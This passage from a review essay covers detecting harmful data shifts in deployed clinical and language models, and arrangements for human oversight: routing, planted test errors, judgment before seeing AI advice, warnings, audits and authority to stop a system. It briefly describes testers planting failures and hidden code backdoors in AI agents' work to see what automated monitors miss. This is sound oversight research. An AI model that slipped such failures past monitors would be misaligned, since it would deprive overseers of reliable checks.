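Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Their model predicted which patients would die in hospital within two weeks, and their detector compared the model's outputs over time. They found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but a detector that looked at only the latest 14 days raised an alarm in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. A long window provides more cases, but it can hide a short shift by mixing it with normal weeks.

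By then everyone in a hospital knew about the pandemic, so the alarm would mainly have been useful for showing that this model was affected. Software is more useful for detecting changes in laboratory testing, because most staff would never hear of them. At one hospital, the detector recognised changes in how many blood tests doctors ordered for heart failure and blood clots. Both changes made predictions worse for some groups of patients, including those with lung disease. When two other hospitals introduced a more sensitive test for heart damage, the detector found no shift.

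Subasri and colleagues also let alarms trigger updates to the model, which worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule. They seem to have chosen the best settings by comparing results over the same months, which a hospital could not do in advance. They report a gain of 0.44 over a model that was never updated, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure may be a misprint, because it would mean the old model ranked patients hardly better than at random.

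In Southampton, too, drift was detectable in the inputs before it was detectable in accuracy. Duckworth and colleagues found clear changes in who came to the emergency department in March 2020, but no significant fall in the model's accuracy during those first weeks. They suggest also tracking how much each input contributes to predictions. Breathing rate's contribution peaked in December 2019, perhaps because of influenza, and again in March 2020.

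### A risk score for five million veterans

Whether anyone notices a problem can depend on the measure used. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate patients' risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. They compared scores from 2016 and 2020, for more than five million veterans in each year, and treated the top tenth as high-risk.

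| Measure | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans who went into hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Share of those veterans whom the score had flagged | 48% | 48% |
| Share of flagged veterans who went into hospital or died | 18.3% | 14.3% |

Someone who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change, but the measure in the last row fell by more than a fifth, which Kolla and colleagues equate to 18,288 more false positives.

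But the fall is a poor measure of the score's quality. The score flags 100 of every 1,000 veterans each year, however many fall ill. In 2016, about 38 of the 1,000 were hospitalized or died, and the score had flagged 18 of them. In 2020 only 30 were hospitalized or died, and the score had flagged 14, the same 48%. The drop from 18 to 14 was almost entirely due to fewer cases, probably because people avoided hospitals during the pandemic. Retraining the model would not have prevented it, though a higher threshold could have kept more low-risk veterans off the list.

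The change still mattered to the health service, which uses the list to judge how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care. Kolla and colleagues also found that predicted risks no longer matched actual ones for the highest-risk patients. They worked from old records, so the study shows what monitoring could detect but not how quickly a live system would have detected it.

Other models remained useful during the pandemic. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tracked predictions of sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. The models ranked patients as well as before. Calibration drifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to make decisions based on the models significantly less useful. The hospitals would not have had a surge of sepsis alerts like the one in Michigan.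 Most of the researchers worked for the company that developed the models, which is a reason for some caution. If the findings are right, a detector monitoring calibration would have raised alarms that required no action.

### Monitoring language models

Language models are harder to monitor because their inputs and outputs are free text, and a question can have many good answers. Software therefore has to turn each conversation into numbers first. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) suggests tracking the length of answers, their similarity in meaning to earlier ones, task-specific measures of quality, and user satisfaction. Counting technical errors isn't enough, since a model that has got worse still returns an answer.

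The same paper describes a case from March 2023, when developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's API noticed that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in another style. OpenAI had announced no update. Reports on a developer forum revealed the change about 168 hours after it began, and no monitoring system had raised an alarm. Users noticed first, as they did with the later faults in Claude. This is better evidence that few companies were monitoring the right things than that a good detector would have missed the change.

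Companies have since begun to monitor language models on a very large scale. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system for an application with hundreds of millions of users. Because privacy rules limit access to what users write, the software works on structured summaries of their requests. It measures how far current requests have moved from the ones developers use for testing, and generates artificial requests to update the tests. Some summaries also include information about users' satisfaction, but linking the summaries to the quality of answers is still future work. The system can therefore detect changes in what users ask for, but not yet whether the answers have become worse.

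A fixed reference period may also become unsuitable for comparison. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* points to research on groups of AI agents that learn from experience or face users who adapt to them. If such a system changes every week by design, its behaviour will always differ from last year's, and somebody has to decide which differences matter.

### No direct contest between people and detectors

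Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which human reviewers and drift detectors look for the same failures in the same stream of cases. A fair experiment would have to give both equal access to the data and compare how quickly they detect failures at the same rate of false alarms. It would also need to include several kinds of failure, since people and software are likely to miss different ones.

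Evidence on detectors in ordinary use is also limited. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested the method offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic journals, and much of it came from vendors. The case for replacing human review with software rests largely on simulations, though studies of human review are often artificial too.

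The hospital studies described earlier come closest to comparing automated detection with human review. Users reported most of the known faults, but many hospitals may have had little automated monitoring that could have detected them. Software has its clearest advantage in detecting missing outputs, which reviewers are worst at noticing. The four-day failure that drew no complaints was one such case.

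Naveed and colleagues found that, in practice, software mostly handles monitoring and alarms, while people still do much of the work of choosing what to monitor, investigating alarms and responding to them. *DriftGuard* automatically retrains forecasting models after most drifts but calls for human review after severe ones. In those severe cases, retraining cut the forecast error by 55% but still left it well above normal.

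People who respond to automated alarms still face the problem of rare events. Suppose a harmful shift occurs once a year and a detector tests the data every day with a 5% false alarm rate. The engineer on call will receive about 18 false alarms for each real one. After a few months, the engineer has good reason to expect that the next alarm is false, much like a baggage screener who rarely sees a weapon. Leest and colleagues quote an engineer who complained of "alert fatigue" and of lacking the expertise to know when to act. Engineers on call often look after models that other teams built for parts of the business they don't know.

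Leest and colleagues propose collecting that expertise in advance. Experts describe events that could make a model wrong and estimate how each would change its inputs. When a detector raises an alarm, software compares how well each scenario explains the new data. Suppose that 20% of a shop's customers are normally under 25, and that experts expect 40% during a campaign aimed at young people. If 8 of the next 20 customers are under 25, the campaign explains this better than normal conditions by a factor of

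(0.4 / 0.2)⁸ × (0.6 / 0.8)¹² ≈ 8

In their simulations, Leest and colleagues required a factor of at least 5 before accepting a scenario. The engineer would then see that a campaign is the likely cause and that the model needs no repair. The method identified scenarios more accurately when the experts' estimates were close or when the experts admitted they were unsure.

They have not yet reported whether the method helps engineers at work. The method also covers only events that somebody has thought of. A novel failure matches no scenario, so the engineer has to find someone who knows what has changed, such as a nurse, a purchasing manager or a customer.

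## Ways of organising review so that shifts are caught

Defenders and sceptics of human review disagree partly because they have different arrangements in mind. A nurse who can get a model paused and a clerk who must approve 300 outputs a day are both humans in the loop, but evidence about one is a poor guide to the other.

### What effective oversight requires

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary to reduce its risks. To monitor the system, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible given its cost and the time available. Oversight can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. Ofqual's advisory group lacked authority, and the call workers in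 Allegheny County lacked information because their screen did not show the inputs to the score.

The framework also distinguishes three levels of success. At the lowest, people take over when the system fails. At the next, they find and override its wrong outputs. At the highest, people and AI together do better than either alone. An organisation that wants protection against a rare shift may need only the lowest.

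This definition makes oversight deliberate, so an organisation has to assign it to someone. A user who happens to notice a fault is not an overseer, although users reported most of the known faults in hospital alerts. The researchers applied a template based on the framework to four uses of AI, including hiring and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring case, they found by writing down who did what that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They did not measure whether the template helped anyone catch more errors.

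*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is conceptual. The table shows that few arrangements have been tried during a real shift.

| Arrangement | Weakness it addresses | Closest test to a real shift |
|---|---|---|
| Routing unusual cases to people | Nobody can study every case closely | Simulated shifts |
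| Planted test cases | People miss rare errors | None, only rare targets of a known kind |
| Judgment before the model's answer | The model's answer sways the reviewer | None, only a model of constant accuracy |
| Warnings about AI error | Reviewers expect too few errors | A simulated decline, in which an instruction to be sceptical did not help |
| Audits of a random sample | Nobody knows the overall error rate | None, mainly arithmetic |
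| Reporting and authority to stop | Doubts don't reach anyone who can act | Real faults and the pandemic |

### Routing unusual cases to people

In a routing system, software decides some cases and sends the rest to a person. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, built one from records of people's past decisions and their results. One part of the software, the policy, chooses an action. Another, the router, gives each case x a number d(x) between 0 and 1, and a person gets the case if d(x) is above 0.5. The software learns by maximising the sum, over past cases, of

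d(x) · (r − C) + (1 − d(x)) · [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · r

Here a is the action a person took, r is the reward it brought and C is the cost of the person's time. π(a | x) is the chance that the policy would take the same action, and π₀(a | x) is the chance that people took it in such cases. The fraction is needed because the records contain only the results of actions people chose. If people offered a discount to half of similar customers and the policy would offer it to all, each recorded discount counts twice towards the policy's score.

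The router learns only from past cases, so it can't reliably predict who would do better on a case unlike them. The researchers therefore added an out-of-distribution module, which compares each new case with the training data before it reaches the router. Cases that differ too much go straight to a person, and the router assigns the rest as usual. To set the threshold, the researchers took a small set of cases from after the shift, with known results, and chose the value that would have earned the most.

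The table gives total rewards, which are comparable only within a row.

| Test | People alone | Policy alone | Router | Router with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, small shift | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
| Artificial data, large shift | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |
| Trained on handwritten digits, tested on street numbers | 43,066 | 6,083 | 19,912 | 43,066 |
| Sentences from biomedical papers | 425 | 347 | 327 | 425 |

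The module made little difference under a small shift and helped under a large one. In the last two tests it sent every case to people, which amounts to switching the policy off. That may be the right response, but if people normally handle 5% of cases, they would suddenly have 20 times as much work.

The tests also favoured people, because the shift could not make them less accurate. The researchers simulated the people who read the digits and assumed they would read street numbers as well as handwritten ones. For the sentences, crowd workers had labelled the whole collection before the researchers divided it into training and test data. Liu and colleagues' participants, by contrast, became less accurate on young defendants too. Choosing the module's setting also requires results from after the shift, which a bank or hospital might not have for months.

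Routing fails when the module misses the shift. In Allegheny County, the module would probably have treated the calls with false zeros as normal, because families without a history are common. It would also miss concept drift.

### Planting errors among real cases

Airports give baggage screeners regular practice at finding rare targets. Software projects a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag, and screeners who spot it then learn that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, a screener whose detection rate falls too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

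The rate measures performance on real threats only if the planted ones look real. When 51 screeners at the same airport rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners catch 98% of these unrealistic images, an overall rate of 88% would mean that they catch only about 83% of the realistic ones.

Planted cases can also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls, with a T in one of every ten displays. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed 50 extra displays containing a T into the 250 real ones and pointed out each planted T afterwards. False alarms did not rise, although they had in the earlier experiment with bursts of frequent targets.

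This benefit did not extend to types of target that the researchers never planted. In a second experiment, people searched for both a T and an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the Os, and vice versa. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at items resembling the target they had seen most often and did not search more of the display, which may explain the result. Planting familiar errors may therefore help reviewers catch more of those errors without helping them catch novel failures.

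Planted errors are still valuable for measurement, and AI companies seem to have used them mainly to test monitoring software. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, has planted failures in the work of AI agents to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors miss. Nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the agents' work after those monitors. The paper proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and reporting the share that neither software nor staff catch.

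Testing reviewers with planted errors takes time. If one output in 50 contains a planted error and a reviewer checks 20 outputs a day, it takes 250 working days to test that reviewer on 100 planted errors. The organisation must also make sure that a planted error never takes effect if the reviewer misses it. Single planted errors test only whether reviewers correct individual cases. To test whether reviewers notice that the model itself has broken, an organisation would have to plant a run of related errors and see whether anyone reported a wider problem.

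### Asking for the reviewer's judgment first

A reviewer who answers before seeing the model's output can't be swayed by it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of this idea with an AI that was right 92.5% of the time about whether two photographs showed the same person. In one experiment, 80 people could request the AI's answer. They requested it for 27% of the pairs and were no more accurate overall than when they always saw it.

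In another experiment, 86 people gave an answer first and saw the AI's only if it differed. They then changed their answer 44% of the time. Their final answers were right 93.2% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 92.3% when the AI's answer appeared from the start.

Having people answer before they saw the AI's answer made them worse at catching its errors. By the published figures, they ended up with the AI's wrong answer 38% of the time if they answered first and 28% of the time if they saw its answer immediately. In most of the cases where they had answered first, they had given the same wrong answer as the AI, so the software showed them nothing. In the rest, they had answered correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Kokje and colleagues' conclusion that delaying advice can reduce overreliance holds only if one leaves out the pairs on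 which the person and the AI made the same mistake.

Answering first helped when the AI was right, which it usually was, but immediate advice could work better after a shift. If the AI's accuracy fell to 60% and people kept responding the same way, they would be right about 82% of the time after answering first and 85% with immediate advice. This projection is rough because each person saw only three wrong answers in each set of 40 pairs and the AI's accuracy never changed.

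First answers may be more useful for noticing that a model has changed. In the earlier example of a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, a fault that doubles the model's error rate from 10% to 20% raises the reviewer's rate of disagreement with the model from 26% to 32%. By the formula for pooled complaints, detecting this rise takes about 350 first answers, which ten reviewers checking 20 cases a day each would produce in two days. Reviewers don't have to wait for outcomes, and they give their first answers before the model's answers can influence them and hide the rise. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and test software, recommends recording these first answers and the rate of disagreement.

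Reviewers who must answer before seeing the model's output have to work through each case unaided, which uses up much of the time the model was meant to save. An organisation could limit this by asking for first answers on only a random sample of cases.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Warnings take much less effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by researchers at the University of Deusto and the University of La Rioja in Spain, reports three experiments. The third is the source of the earlier example of people who went on making an AI's mistakes after it was turned off. In all three, participants played doctors and judged whether images contained more dark or more light cells. They classified 60 images with an AI's advice and then 25 without it. The AI was wrong about all ten images in which the two colours were split 60 to 40 in a particular direction, and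 right about the other 50.

The first experiment had 175 students. The researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and told a third nothing about its accuracy. The second had 198 online participants, half of whom read a warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but never had help from an AI. The table shows the share of errors on the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

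| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | About 30% | About 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | About 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

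In the first experiment, the only statistically significant difference between groups at any one stage was in the second half of the assisted images, where people who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who had read nothing. The general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment, but in the third it had hardly any while the AI was on.

The paper argues that the warning in the third experiment still protected people's later judgment. Once the AI was off, unwarned participants differed significantly from those who had never used it, while warned participants did not. But the difference between warned and unwarned participants, 15% against 24%, was not significant either. Together, the three experiments suggest that warnings probably help, though how much they help varies a good deal.

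Participants often knew that the AI made mistakes and followed it anyway. In the first experiment, the group that had read nothing about accuracy guessed that 22% of the AI's recommendations were wrong; the true figure was 17%. In the second, 82% of unwarned participants said they had noticed errors.

The warnings did no obvious harm, since in the first experiment all three groups did about equally well on images where the AI was right. That may be because the task was easy enough for people to check the advice at a glance. Peters and Scharlau used harder tasks, and their instruction to be sceptical had no measurable benefit. Reviewers also can't learn from a general warning that a model is worse this month than last. Warnings attached to particular unusual cases, such as those DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested, are more informative but depend on software that recognises the cases.

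### Auditing a random sample

An organisation can also check a few outputs thoroughly instead of checking all of them quickly. The earlier formula for the chance of seeing no failures in n cases also gives the sample size needed. The table gives the number of cases needed for a 95% chance of finding an error, for an auditor who recognises every error and for one who recognises half.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Recognises every error | Recognises half |
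|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Suppose a company produces 10,000 outputs a week. Reviewing each one for one minute takes 167 hours, while auditing 300 of them for ten minutes each takes 50 hours. If 1% of the outputs are wrong, the audit will almost certainly find an error, but it will find only about three of the 100, and the other 97 will take effect. Audits are useful for detecting problems in the system as a whole, but they cannot replace review where each error does serious harm.

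Finding one error doesn't prove that a model has changed. An auditor who recognises every error needs to review about 70 cases to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, and about 800 to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. To find a single example of a failure that occurs in one case in 10,000, the auditor would need to review about 30,000 cases, which is three weeks of the company's entire output.

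Audits can also find missing outputs if auditors sample patients rather than alerts. At the Boston hospital where the reminder about lead tests for two-year-olds disappeared, a monthly check of 30 children due for the test would have found all 30 reminders missing the first time.

### Reporting a fault and stopping the system

Of these arrangements, reporting channels have the most evidence from real faults. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 incidents in a system of AI agents in daily use. People who checked the results from a user's point of view noticed about 70% of the incidents. Ordinary tests caught almost none of the failures that produced wrong but plausible results. Some faults went unnoticed for 13 hours, and others for up to 60 days.

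The developers then wrote software that checks daily for each known pattern of failure. It detected none of the four incidents they had held back to test it. A person therefore still has to discover each new kind of failure before software can check for it. This account covers one system and comes from the people who run it, but it fits the hospital studies, in which users found many faults that their systems' developers had missed.

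A warning achieves little unless it reaches someone who can act. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects a wrong report and notices a pattern of similar errors. A committee can then restrict the AI to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions, tell the hospital's digital team and report the fault to the vendor. A partial stop is less disruptive than a complete one, so staff can justify it on weaker evidence.

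Staff can be right to pause a model even when it is probably working. Suppose that pausing it for a day costs $20,000 and that a broken model does $200,000 of harm in a day. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is broken exceeds 10%, so staff who followed this rule might make up to nine unnecessary pauses for every necessary one. If managers treat each unnecessary pause as a blunder, staff will wait until they are nearly certain that the model is broken, and it will go on doing harm in the meantime.

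*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but can't exercise independent judgment. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority they need, and whether the organisation protects them when they use that authority. An organisation could, for example, run a fire drill in which it tells a nurse or an engineer that a model has failed and times how long it takes to get the model switched off.

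To stop a model, an organisation also needs another way to do the work. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, and nurses in Michigan could still recognise sepsis without alerts. An organisation whose staff no longer do the work themselves may have the authority to stop a model but no way to carry on without it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore recommends that reviewers regularly practise the task unaided, and that the organisation measure how many planted faults they catch during this practice.
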